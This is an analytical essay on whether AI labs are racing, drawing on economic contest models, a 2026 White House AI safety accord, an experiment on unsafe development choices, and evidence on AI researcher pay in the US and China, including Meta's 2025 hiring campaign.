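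The race depends strongly on the contest strength. At half Gan's value, the laboratories put 8% of compute into research and take 29 months. At twice Gan's value, they put in the maximum of 95% and take less than 15 months. In some cases, such as when the full-speed takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, no contest strength leads racing laboratories to put 50% of compute into research.

Even a perfect record of capital expenditure would not help to measure the contest in this model. Compute doubles every six months whatever the laboratories decide, so the industry builds the same data centres in an all-out race as under the common rule, where research gets only 0.06% of the compute. The race changes how the laboratories divide their compute between research and customers. Real companies surely buy more chips when they are racing, but this division may still be a better indicator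 than spending. It is also much harder to see from outside.

In the model, with three laboratories and Gan's chosen prize, a small change in one laboratory's research share has no effect on what the others choose. A statistician estimating reaction coefficients from small changes would therefore find no reaction, even in the middle of an intense race. The others do respond to larger changes. If one laboratory drops to the common-rule share, the other two cut theirs from 50% to 35%. Together, these cuts achieve 27% of the risk reduction that binding all three to the rule would.

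Gan also disagrees with Loury about the effect of adding rivals. In Gan's main version, each laboratory puts 11% of its compute into research when there are two laboratories, 50% when there are three, and the maximum when there are four or five. The share rises because each new laboratory is another competitor to take the prize from, and because it reduces the part of the danger that each laboratory counts as its own. The second effect depends on the assumption that the total danger at a given research share stays the same regardless of the number of laboratories. If each new laboratory adds its own danger instead, research shares can fall as laboratories join.

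### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page agreement on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of controls. Companies are to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent outside auditor, and give oversight to an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new legal requirements. The accord's only reference to compulsion, quoted in Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary*, is that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

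The accord sets no limit on speed. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, lists pressing ahead among its terms. Gan concludes that the accord will not slow the race, because each laboratory still has as much to gain from going faster. Audits might reduce the danger by making companies put more into safety, but racing would undo part of the benefit. If every laboratory raised its safety share from 5% to 25%, research would rise from 50% to 75% of compute, and the risk of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%. Under a common rule with the same safety share, the risk would be about 4%.

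That conclusion follows because Gan models the accord as leaving the prize and the choice of speed untouched. He doesn't model how well the audits work. The signatories have also agreed to meet regularly on safety standards. These meetings could in principle lead to an agreement on pace, though Gan notes that they may raise antitrust concerns. The accord gives no reason to expect spending to fall.

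### Can rivals slow down without a rule?

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses one research share and keeps it throughout, so it can't offer to slow down for as long as the others do. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) allows such offers. Its two firms can change speed at any moment, from a complete pause to a maximum, while safety knowledge advances steadily at less than the maximum speed. Disaster becomes possible only when the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, and a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

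Suppose that profits grow by 4% a year if both firms race and by 2% if both keep level with safety. If the danger is constant once they pass the safety threshold, both do better by keeping level whenever racing carries a disaster rate of more than 2% a year. They may still race, because a firm that gets ahead alone also takes profit from its rival. Fudenberg and Koh find that, of these two patterns, only racing can last when the danger is low and only restraint can last when it is high. In between, either can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other. Two industries with the same prize, danger and technology could therefore have very different research budgets.

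Restraint in this model can also look like a race. The leading firm stops at a chosen distance beyond safety and waits, while the follower goes at full speed until it catches up. An outsider who saw only the follower's budget could not tell that the leader had paused.

Fudenberg and Koh also differ from Armstrong and colleagues on secrecy. In their model, restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while before releasing them, because a firm that cheats can build a longer lead before its rival responds. Armstrong and colleagues found that knowledge of rivals adds to the danger. But their teams choose a safety level only once, so they can use that knowledge to decide how much risk to take, but not to catch a rival cheating. Frontier laboratories release AI models every few months and can respond to one another, so Fudenberg and Koh's model fits them better on this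 point.

Some economists doubt that a shared danger restrains anyone. In Tan (2026), *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a catastrophe harms both players whichever of them causes it, so the harm cancels out of the decision whether to wait, and a worse catastrophe does not deter the race. The disagreement with Fudenberg and Koh is about what a player expects its rival to do. Tan assumes by default that the rival will accelerate, so waiting offers no protection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm can make the world safer by pausing, at least if the other firm has reason to pause too.

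### An experiment on falling behind

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people recruited online and told them to act as companies developing a technology. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player in front at the end won a prize of 100 units, but a winner who had chosen unsafe development could lose everything. The probability of that loss rose with the share of unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

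The researchers registered two main predictions in advance, and both failed. Players chose unsafe development about equally often at maximum risks of 60% and 90%, with a standardised difference of 0.03, where 0.2 usually counts as small. Players' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand, did not predict their choices either. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by 0.34 and 0.32. The regression coefficients suggest that players in this group chose unsafe development more often, but a figure caption states the opposite.

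The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions by 338 people in 172 pairs. The clearest pattern was that players imitated their opponents. In the simpler regressions, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. In the full regressions, which let the effects depend on one another, the ratio was 1.8 to 1.9 when the player's own last choice had been safe. In the type of model the researchers had preregistered, it was about 1.3 and narrowly missed statistical significance.

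The evidence on position is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen safe development, each step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by 26%, but this was significant in only one of the two full regressions (p = 0.048, against 0.113 in the other). If the player had just chosen unsafe development and the opponent safe, the same estimates imply that a lead raised the odds by about 19%. In the simpler regressions, being ahead was also associated with slightly more unsafe play, though not significantly. "Matching a rival drives unsafe development" would have been a better title, although the evidence for that comes from people playing for small sums in a game where the risk fell only on the player who took it.

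### Working backwards from spending to the contest

Modellers choose a prize and a number of rivals and work out the resulting effort, but an observer of the AI race sees only some of the effort and wants to know what caused it. High spending could reflect a close race, a large prize or many rivals, and an observer can't tell which from the total alone. In the example based on Loury's model, five companies competing for $100 billion spend $36.8 billion between them, and two companies competing for about $151 billion would spend the same. An observer can easily count the companies but can't look up what they believe the prize is worth.

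Changes over time are more informative, if the observer has a separate measure of who is ahead, such as the performance of released models. Harris and Vickers would expect two companies in a contest to spend more when the gap between them narrows and less when it widens. Ordinary customer demand would not obviously produce this pattern. A follower that spends more as it falls behind could also be in a contest, because that behaviour fits Doraszelski's model.

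Low spending is even harder to interpret. The prize may be small, or the competitors may all be holding back because they fear a disaster. A laboratory may also have cut its budget because it is too far behind to win, while the leader spends less because it has no close rival. Their combined spending would then fall just as one of them was about to win.

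## Researcher pay in the United States and China

Pay for top AI researchers has risen steeply in both the United States and China. Companies can order more chips and wait for them, but very few people have directed the training of a frontier model, and nearly all of them already have jobs, often with a competitor. Rising pay could therefore be evidence of rivalry. But a company with more customers and more compute will pay more for a good researcher whether or not it is racing anyone, and most published figures don't separate the two motives.

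### US earnings from 2001 to 2021

The best systematic evidence on researcher pay comes from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which linked 42,000 AI researchers to earnings records at the US Census Bureau. The records come from state unemployment insurance and cover more than 95% of private-sector employment, so they don't depend on what researchers or recruiters tell journalists.

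The economists began with Microsoft Academic Graph, a database of scientific papers. For each author, they searched the Census files for people of that name living within 50 miles of the institution on the paper. The search often produced several candidates, so they kept the one who had worked for that institution within two years of the paper's publication. They found a match for 63% of the author–paper pairs. They classed people as AI researchers if the field they had published in most was AI or a related one, such as computer vision or mathematical optimisation. "Industry" in the study means any main job outside higher education, so it includes hospitals and banks as well as companies like Google.

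These are the earnings at roughly the 99th percentile, the level that only 1% of each group exceeded, in 2015 dollars:

| Group | 2001 | 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in industry | $595,000 | $1.94 million | +226% |
| AI researchers in universities | $301,000 | $392,000 | +30% |
| All scientists in industry | $840,000 | $1.3 million | +55% |
| All scientists in universities | $400,000 | $530,000 | +33% |

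The comparison with other scientists makes a general rise in top salaries an unlikely explanation. Something particular to AI was pushing up pay, mostly at the top. Men doing AI research in industry earned an average of $120,000 in 2001–2010 and only $158,000 in 2011–2021, while women's average earnings rose from $88,000 to $113,000. Over the same periods, the number of AI researchers in industry grew from about 7,500 to 18,000. When pay and numbers rise together, demand has usually grown faster than supply.

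Akcigit and colleagues link the growth in demand to technical progress. Top pay began to rise sharply in the early 2010s, when large image collections, graphics processors and better neural networks together made AI research much more productive. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer design behind today's language models. After that year, young academics began leaving more often for large, long-established companies, but not for smaller or newer ones. Companies with a lot of data and compute could make better use of researchers than before. They may also have been watching one another, but the earnings records contain no evidence of this.

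The records also leave out unexercised options, capital gains on shares, and most fees for consulting and contract work. People who never publish don't appear, which is a growing problem because researchers publish much less after they move to industry. The records count shares when they vest (when the employee comes to own them) and options when the employee exercises them, so a researcher whose employer's share price has tripled since the grant appears to have had a large pay rise. The most serious gap is that the series stops in 2021, before ChatGPT and the boom that followed.

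### OpenAI's share awards

Pay data for the boom itself come only from company documents, leaks and estimates. The most quoted figure, from a Wall Street Journal report summarised in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Outpaces Tech Companies With $1.5 Million Stock Compensation Per Employee*, is OpenAI's average stock-based pay of about $1.5 million in 2025. Across roughly 4,000 employees, that is about $6 billion, which the Journal put at 46% of the company's expected revenue. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) describes audited accounts showing revenue of $13.07 billion, and 46% of that is also about $6 billion, so the figures are at least consistent.

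The average covers everyone at OpenAI, including sales staff and lawyers, and excludes their salaries. It isn't comparable with the Census figures, which cover total earnings at the top of a much broader group. Still, $1.94 million in 2015 dollars is about $2.6 million at 2025 prices, and the average OpenAI employee was receiving more than half of that in shares alone.

The publicly filed accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary support the leak. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 staff that year, at a total cost of £258 million. Share awards made up £168 million of this, or about £1.5 million per person. Wages and salaries came to £87.3 million, or about £794,000 per person. Total staff costs rose about fourfold from £60.7 million the year before, but the company was also expanding quickly, so this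 doesn't mean that individual pay rose fourfold.

The wages matter more than their size suggests, because the value of the share awards depends on what investors think OpenAI is worth. If a company gives each new researcher the same number of shares every year and its valuation doubles, the reported share pay for new recruits also doubles. If it sets the award in dollars instead, reported pay stays the same and each recruit gets half as many shares. In either case, the shares that existing staff hold double in value. According to Jacobs, in *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it*, OpenAI raised money at a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026. Ingham writes that by October it was reportedly seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Before allowing for newly issued shares, an employee whose shares were worth $1.5 million at the first valuation would have about $2.5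 million at the second, even if OpenAI had not offered any more pay.

IBTimes UK reports that Anthropic's staff options were worth $98.2 billion on paper in June 2026, with an average exercise price of $2.89 a share. Companies normally set the exercise price at the share's value on the grant date, so nearly all of the $98.2 billion comes from the later rise in Anthropic's valuation.

A higher valuation also makes poaching more expensive. Employees who leave usually lose their unvested shares, and a competitor has to compensate them for the loss. Offers can therefore rise with valuations even if competitors want the person no more than before. A crash in valuations would lower offers and might make it look as though the race had ended when it was still going on.

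This is also why comparisons with older companies are misleading. The Journal's analysis found that OpenAI's average was 34 times that of 18 large technology companies in the year before they went public, and seven times Google's in 2003. Few companies have been worth nearly as much as OpenAI before going public. Share awards also cost a company no cash when it makes them. The $6 billion is a cost to OpenAI's shareholders, who now own a smaller part of the company, but OpenAI couldn't have spent it on chips that year instead.

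### What recruiters report from China

The Chinese evidence is more recent but weaker, since nearly all of it rests on recruiters and unnamed employees. The fullest account is 华尔街见闻's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a 2026 article from the technology outlet 36Kr that the financial site republished. It describes these levels of yearly pay, including shares and bonuses:

| Group | Package in yuan | Package in dollars | Number of people |
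|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | over 100 million | over $13.9 million | a few in each company's model team |
| Well-known specialists | over 10 million | over $1.39 million | 10 to 20 at each large company |
| Most sought-after new graduates | 5 million or more | $695,000 or more | dozens at each company |
| Ordinary model researchers | 2–3 million | $278,000–$417,000 | the largest group |

An employee of a large company told 36Kr that an ordinary researcher would now accept at least 2 million yuan, up from 1 million the year before. Doctoral interns in core areas at ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Tencent and Alibaba can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half of what the average doctoral intern earned in a month two years earlier. This comparison exaggerates the rise because the daily figure is for the best-paid interns, while the monthly figure is an average.

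ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) relays figures from Tech Planet, another Chinese outlet. Recruiters told Tech Planet that an outside offer to a senior researcher at DeepSeek, a leading Chinese laboratory, must now be at least 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) to be competitive. The article also states that core specialists with three to five years' experience at DeepSeek, ByteDance and Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi models, routinely get 10 million yuan or more. This is hard to reconcile with 36Kr's report that only 10 to 20 people at each large company earn that much, unless "core" refers to very few people.

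Recruiters have a financial interest in such numbers, since they usually earn a percentage of the salaries they negotiate. They also mostly see people who are changing jobs, and companies pay more to attract someone than to keep an employee who isn't looking to leave. ChinaTechNews adds that companies which used to make offers to middling candidates now want almost only people with proven experience at leading laboratories. That would raise the average offer even if no individual's pay had changed.

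A partner at the recruitment firm Bosi Talent told Tech Planet that only about a dozen companies in China can still sustain heavy spending on pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model. Having fewer employers should normally lower pay for people with that skill, so if pay has risen anyway, the remaining companies must want them much more. Loury's model of a research contest allows for this, because in it each company spends more when it has fewer rivals. But the recruiter also describes a cooling in general-purpose models and rapid growth in commercial uses, so some of the new demand for researchers may come from customer demand rather than rivalry between companies.

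### Why pay can rise without more rivalry

Under the superstar effect, a small advantage in ability can lead to much higher pay. Epoch AI, following the American economist Sherwin Rosen, says the effect requires that one person's work reaches a very large market and that a larger number of less able people would be a poor substitute. Actors meet both conditions, while truck drivers meet neither. In US data, an actor at the 90th percentile earns 4.2 times as much as the median actor, compared with 1.4 times for truck drivers.

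AI researchers also meet both conditions. ChatGPT has almost a billion users, so a researcher whose improvements are worth ten cents more per user each year than the next-best candidate's adds almost $100 million a year. Limited compute prevents companies from making up for less talented researchers by hiring more of them. Epoch AI imagines a laboratory that can run only ten large experiments at a time. A superstar would learn something from three of them and a very good researcher from two, but hiring more very good researchers wouldn't help much, because they would all learn from the same two.

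A researcher can claim much of this value only if more than one employer might hire them, but those employers don't have to be racing to build advanced AI. ChinaTechNews reports that carmakers, pharmaceutical companies and industrial groups have joined the bidding in China, and they want AI for their own products and factories. The superstar effect fits the US figures up to 2021, which show top pay pulling far ahead of the average, but it doesn't easily explain a doubling of minimum pay for ordinary Chinese researchers, which points to a general shortage.

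Trade secrets are another reason for high pay. Chinese researchers use the word "recipe" for what they know about training a model, including its size, the mix of data and the techniques that work. According to 华尔街见闻, one complete experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, or more than 100 million. If a new recruit's knowledge prevents one failed experiment costing 50 million yuan, the saving covers a pay package of 20 million yuan a year for two and a half years. A company might pay this much just to avoid waste, and would pay even more if it also feared being late, so high pay for trade secrets is consistent with both explanations.

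The price of a secret also falls as it spreads. Researchers who change companies take their team's methods with them, and some candidates reveal those methods during job interviews. High pay for secrets may therefore be a sign that knowledge is moving quickly between competitors and that their models are becoming more alike.

The link between pay and compute is the easiest to put into numbers. Suppose a laboratory uses compute costing C a year, and a researcher makes it more productive by a fraction g. The laboratory now gets results that would otherwise have cost (1 + g)C, so the improvement is worth

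V = g × C

With a compute budget of $10 billion and an improvement of 1%, this comes to $100 million a year. The budget is realistic, since OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, which Zitron believes was most likely for training models.

The $100 million is the most the laboratory should pay for that saving, not a prediction of the researcher's salary. If the next-best candidate would improve productivity by 0.9%, choosing the better one is worth only $10 million a year. The improvement may also depend on colleagues or last for several years. A laboratory that can't get all the chips it wants will value the improvement at more than $100 million, because the extra results are worth more to it than the chips would have cost.

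Whatever the right fraction is, a researcher's value grows in proportion to the compute budget. If the budget doubles to $20 billion, the same researcher is worth $200 million, with no change in ability or rivals. At a laboratory spending $1 billion, a researcher would have to improve productivity by 3% to justify pay of $30 million, but at one spending $10 billion, 0.3% is enough. Pay and compute budgets are therefore not independent signals, and an analyst who cites record salaries and record spending on chips as two pieces of evidence for a race may be counting the same thing twice.

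Researchers' pay relative to spending on compute would be more informative than pay alone. If salaries grew faster than the compute budget, researchers would be getting a larger share of the value they create, perhaps because more employers were bidding for them. But no laboratory publishes both its compute budget and its researchers' pay separately from that of other staff.

### Counter-offers, retention grants and poaching

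Rivalry should lead companies to raise pay soon after a competitor tries to hire their staff, to aim the increases at the people that competitor wanted, and to recruit mainly from close competitors.

The clearest American case of a company reacting to a rival's offers is OpenAI in 2025. In August, after Meta had hired more than 20 of its employees with some enormous offers, OpenAI paid one-off bonuses to some research and engineering staff. Some were worth millions of dollars, and NDTV Profit describes the bonuses as a direct response to Meta. OpenAI also stopped making new employees wait six months before their shares began to vest. Most of Silicon Valley uses such waiting periods to limit the risk of staff turnover, according to Jacobs in *OpenAI's employee compensation dwarfs every major tech IPO*. Dropping the wait makes a job offer more attractive, but it also lets someone leave after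 a few months with some shares, so it is better evidence of competition for recruits than of an effort to keep staff.

OpenAI had also told investors that it expected stock-based pay to rise by about $3 billion a year until 2030, from $6 billion to about $21 billion. A steady increase planned years ahead looks more like the cost of growth than a series of responses to competitors.

Recruiters describe a similar reaction in China. ChinaTechNews reports that an unnamed large technology company offered core engineers at model start-ups three times their salaries in late 2025, and that the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them. New recruits also use one company's offer to bargain with another. 华尔街见闻 reports that, where two companies compete closely, some recruits get a higher offer from the second without an interview. People bargain like this in any tight labour market,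 so counter-offers show that employers are competing for the same people without showing what they want them for.

At the end of 2025 ByteDance announced that it would spend 35% more on bonuses and raised the maximum pay at every grade. It has since set a price for its "Doubao shares", which only staff in AI-related businesses receive, and offered to buy them back. 36Kr suggests that these retention measures may have been a response to the loss of nearly 70 technical specialists in a year from Seed, the unit that builds ByteDance's main models. The Doubao shares fit that explanation much better than the bonuses, which went to the whole company and so are weak evidence about AI.

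About 30 of those 70 people went to Tencent and a smaller group to Alibaba, both of which train competing models. This is the best evidence of poaching between close competitors, although it is third-hand and covers only one unit. Other departures are evidence against a race. Several former ByteDance managers and researchers started companies that make AI products and mostly avoided building general-purpose models, and a senior Baidu executive left to run AI at a maker of heavy machinery. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have lost few people, although their researchers are among those recruiters most want. Akcigit and colleagues counted moves from universities to companies but not between competing companies, so there is no comparable American figure.

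The strongest evidence of a race would be spending that makes sense only because of a competitor, and 华尔街见闻 reports two examples. An employee of one large company said that it had listed a competitor's ten most important people and was approaching each of them. It encouraged those who declined to join to start their own businesses and offered to help them find investors, so the competitor would lose researchers even if the company hired none. A ByteDance employee said that Seed keeps two teams of similar ability in the most important research areas, so that work can continue if a competitor hires one of them away. Ordinary demand for researchers explains neither practice. However, each account rests on one unnamed person, and employees may exaggerate how ruthless their company's tactics are.

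Some of the competition for researchers is over things other than pay. Tencent has attracted researchers from Silicon Valley by putting them in charge of teams, and one ByteDance researcher turns down offers from competitors because he thinks they organise their work badly. When two Shanghai start-ups wanted the same doctoral student, he joined the one that had close ties to a university and offered him a teaching post there.

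## Meta's hiring campaign of 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up with the leading AI laboratories by hiring away their researchers. Executives on both sides discussed the offers in public, and within weeks OpenAI was revising its own pay. This is the closest the evidence on pay comes to showing one competitor reacting to another. The most famous figures are the least reliable part of that evidence, because they come from a rival's chief executive or from press reports that Meta disputes or won't discuss.

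### A company that had fallen behind

Meta had plenty of money, but its models were disappointing. According to Fortune (2025), Llama 4, the newest version of its main model family, had fallen short of expectations, and critics accused the company of publishing misleading test results for it. Meta kept delaying the largest version. It also had no "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before answering, and some important Llama researchers had left for competitors.

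Meta tried to buy the AI company Perplexity and Safe Superintelligence, the start-up of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, but both refused. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers, and Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, moved to Meta. The deal raised Scale's valuation from $14 billion to $29 billion (Shibu, 2025, *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*). At the old valuation, 49% would have cost about $6.9 billion, so Meta paid about $7.4 billion extra. Some of the extra may reflect Scale's growth since the earlier valuation, but some was probably the price of hiring Wang.

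Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025) includes the Scale stake in $15.1 billion of equity investments rather than in pay, so Meta's payroll leaves out the largest known sum in the campaign. Such deals are fairly common. In *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*, 宁明亮Seerning (2026) counts at least six in about two years in which a large technology company hired a start-up's key people and paid the start-up separately, for a total of more than $40 billion.

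On 30 June Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, in a memo that Fortune published. Meta defines superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence in every way, a much higher threshold than doing most skilled intellectual work. Zuckerberg also set a nearer goal of reaching the frontier "in the next year or so". He named eleven recruits, of whom seven had worked on OpenAI's models and three of the others came from Google DeepMind or Anthropic. By the end of the summer Meta had hired more than 50 specialists, according to The American Bazaar.

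Customer demand doesn't explain the campaign well. Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, told investors in July that she did not expect generative AI to be a meaningful source of revenue in 2025 or 2026. Zuckerberg said Meta was hurrying because the forecasts of the fastest AI progress had so far been the most accurate. A company that comes to believe advanced AI is closer will spend more even if its rivals have done nothing new. But Meta was also trying to catch up with the companies at the frontier, and it recruited mostly from them.

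Zuckerberg also said that frontier research works best with the smallest group that can hold the whole system in their heads. This helps explain the size of the offers. Even paying 50 people $62.5 million a year each would have cost Meta $3.1 billion, less than 5% of its planned capital expenditure for 2025.

### What Meta offered

Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) brings together most of the reported offers. Three of them became famous:

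| Figure | Who stated it | Period | Conditions | Meta's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million signing bonuses | Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive | Paid on joining, with more than $100 million a year in pay as well | None mentioned | Disputed |
| $250 million for Matt Deitke | New York Times | Four years, with up to $100 million in the first | Not specified | Declined to comment on recruits' pay |
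| $1.5 billion for Andrew Tulloch | Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people | At least six years | Top bonuses and extraordinary share-price growth | "Inaccurate and ridiculous" |

Altman made his claim in a conversation with his brother. Tom's Hardware quotes him saying that Meta had made such offers to "a lot of people" on his team, and that none of his best people had accepted. A very large figure suited him because it made Meta look desperate and his own staff look loyal. Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, called Altman dishonest at a staff meeting that was leaked. But Bosworth objected to the implication that everyone was getting such offers, which leaves open the possibility that some people were. Lucas Beyer, one of three researchers Meta hired from OpenAI's Zurich office, denied that the three had received $100 million bonuses.

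Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, confirmed that Meta's offers were real and called them cheap compared with the value the companies were creating. Meta spokesman Andy Stone denied that anyone had received a $100 million signing bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. If the $100 million was a four-year total, it comes to $25 million a year, slightly less than Epoch AI's estimate for the most sought-after researchers.

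Deitke's reported package averages $62.5 million a year. *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (Fore, 2026) quotes a venture capitalist who said research scientists at a well-established start-up typically receive share grants of $2 million to $4 million. Deitke was 24 and had made his name at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, which isn't a frontier laboratory, so Meta was presumably paying more for his ability than for a competitor's secrets. Axios notes that Meta's packages were often heavily weighted towards stock, so they could lose most of their value if the share price fell.

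The offer to Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, depended even more on future events. Boss Hunting quotes the Journal's description of a billion-dollar package that could have reached $1.5 billion, and Stone's reply that any package depended on the stock rising. If the billion had been entirely in shares, vesting in equal parts over six years, a good but not extraordinary rise of about 12% a year would have turned it into $1.5 billion. Much of the original billion may therefore have depended on targets too.

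Other evidence is less spectacular but easier to trust. Bloomberg reported that Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on its main AI models, received an offer from Meta worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Li told investors that pay would be the second-largest cause of growth in Meta's expenses in 2026, after infrastructure, partly because the company was hiring AI specialists. She gave no figure, but as finance chief she had good reason to be careful about what she told shareholders.

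### How competitors responded

OpenAI reacted quickly to Meta's hiring. Slashdot's *AI Arms Race Drives Engineer Pay To More Than $10 Million*, which quotes the Financial Times, describes a memo in which OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, said he felt "as if someone has broken into our home and stolen something". OpenAI told staff it was looking for creative ways to reward its top people.

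OpenAI's special bonuses followed in early August. In a message quoted by Free Press Journal, Altman linked them to "the movement in the market". Bosworth had said in June that Altman was countering Meta's offers. The two companies disagreed about the size of the offers, but both described OpenAI as adjusting its pay in response to competition for its staff.

According to TechBriefly (2025), about 1,000 researchers and engineers, roughly a third of the company, would receive quarterly payments for two years in shares, cash or a mixture. Top researchers could get several million dollars, and engineers would get hundreds of thousands on average. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, a review of 2025, gives a lower maximum of $1.5 million, citing the Journal. Spreading the payments over two years gives people a reason to stay, which is consistent with a response to poaching.

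Meta had hired a few dozen people from all its competitors combined, and OpenAI raised pay for about a thousand employees. A bid for a few researchers can therefore raise pay for many more. But the bonuses were a small part of OpenAI's spending on staff. If they averaged $1 million each, which is probably too high, they would cost $500 million a year, or a twelfth of the company's $6 billion in stock-based pay for 2025. Altman also told staff that he intended to keep raising pay as the company did better, which would have happened with or without Meta.

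Changes to vesting are weaker evidence of a reaction to Meta, because they began before its hiring campaign. *Amid talent war, OpenAI ends new hire vesting restriction* (Nusca, 2025) reports that OpenAI cut the wait for new employees' first shares from twelve months to six in April 2025. Elon Musk's company xAI made a similar change that summer, and OpenAI dropped the wait altogether in December. Meta may have hastened that last step.

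Other competitors did not openly raise pay in response. 宁明亮Seerning writes that an Anthropic co-founder publicly refused to match Meta's pay, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said some things mattered more than money. Anthropic's research staff nevertheless grew by about 150% in the year to August 2026. Its rising valuation let it compete for researchers without announcing a pay rise. An analyst tracking only changes in pay policy would have seen a reaction at OpenAI but not at Anthropic, though both were competing with Meta for the same people.

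By 2026 Meta was itself making counter-offers. The Pragmatic Engineer, a technology newsletter, confirmed that Meta had offered share grants of more than $1 million, vesting over four years, to engineers who were about to leave for Anthropic or OpenAI. Engineers with offers from smaller AI start-ups got $400,000 and $600,000. Rivalry would explain the difference, because losing an engineer to a close competitor does more harm. But Anthropic and OpenAI probably also pay more than smaller start-ups, so matching their offers would cost more in any case. The newsletter confirmed only a handful of cases.

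### Who came and who left

Altman's claim that none of his best people had accepted was at least partly wrong by the end of June, according to *Meta poaches OpenAI researchers for ‘superintelligence’ effort* (Sternlicht, 2025). One of the recruits, Shengjia Zhao, a co-creator of ChatGPT, became chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory. But many others refused. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted Chen as saying that half of his direct reports had turned Meta down. He suggested that researchers stayed because they believed in OpenAI's direction and its chances of being first to artificial general intelligence.

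They may also have refused for financial reasons, since a researcher who turned down a larger package from Meta might have ended up richer. OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion in March 2025 and about 2.8 times that a year later. Meta was worth $1.8 trillion in June 2025 and would have had to pass $5 trillion to grow by the same factor.

Tulloch also turned Meta down, but *Andrew Tulloch leaves Thinking Machines Lab for Meta* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that he changed his mind in October 2025. Gizmodo's *Andrew Tulloch, Poster Child for Out-of-Control AI Spending, Reportedly Quits Meta* notes that his actual pay is unknown. He left in September 2026, just after Meta released Muse, a personal AI agent. According to TNW's *Andrew Tulloch, Meta's star AI recruit, is leaving*, the Journal reported that he was joining Anthropic, though neither company had confirmed it. Even if his contract resembled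 the offer he had refused, he stayed for less than one of its six or more years, so Meta almost certainly never paid the $1.5 billion that newspapers repeated for a year.

Staff numbers suggest heavy turnover. People in AI, a firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles, counted 778 research scientists joining Meta in the twelve months to August 2026 and 785 leaving, a net loss of seven. The firm estimated Meta's attrition at about 19% a year, the highest of four frontier laboratories, 宁明亮Seerning reports. That rate implies a pool of roughly 4,100 people, so the 50 or so specialists hired in the summer of 2025 made up only about 1% of it. The count gives famous and unknown researchers equal weight, and depends on how people describe themselves on LinkedIn. Some of those who left may have been laid off, since Meta cut 8,000 employees in May 2026.

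Meta's costs were still rising after the layoffs. AdExchanger reports that its quarterly expenses rose by 55% to $42 billion, and Li again listed pay for technical recruits, particularly AI specialists, among the causes. A company can cut thousands of jobs while bidding more aggressively for AI researchers, so its total headcount is a poor guide to how hard it is competing.

### Did the money buy progress?

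In October 2026 Meta introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and the higher-priced Muse Wonder Full, and claimed state-of-the-art results on agent tasks. In November the independent tester Artificial Analysis gave Muse Wonder 44 on its Intelligence Index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. It did not score Muse Wonder Full in that comparison, so the gap between the companies' best models may be smaller than 21 points. Unless the Full version is far better, Meta had not reached the frontier by this measure sixteen months after Zuckerberg's memo.

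That result is disappointing against Meta's own target, but it doesn't mean that the campaign failed. Competitors kept improving, so Meta could have made a lot of progress without closing the gap. The score of 44 also doesn't show how much the recruits contributed, because nobody knows what Meta would have built with its old team. It might have scored 40, in which case the recruits achieved little, or it might have given up on frontier models altogether.

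Meta was also buying far more compute, which would probably have improved its models under the old team too. The recruits' value depends on that compute, so the effects of the two can't simply be added together. The upheaval of creating a new division may also have offset some of the gains by driving away good people and delaying useful work. It would help to compare Meta with a similar company that bought as many chips without a hiring spree, but no company is similar enough for one comparison to be strong evidence.

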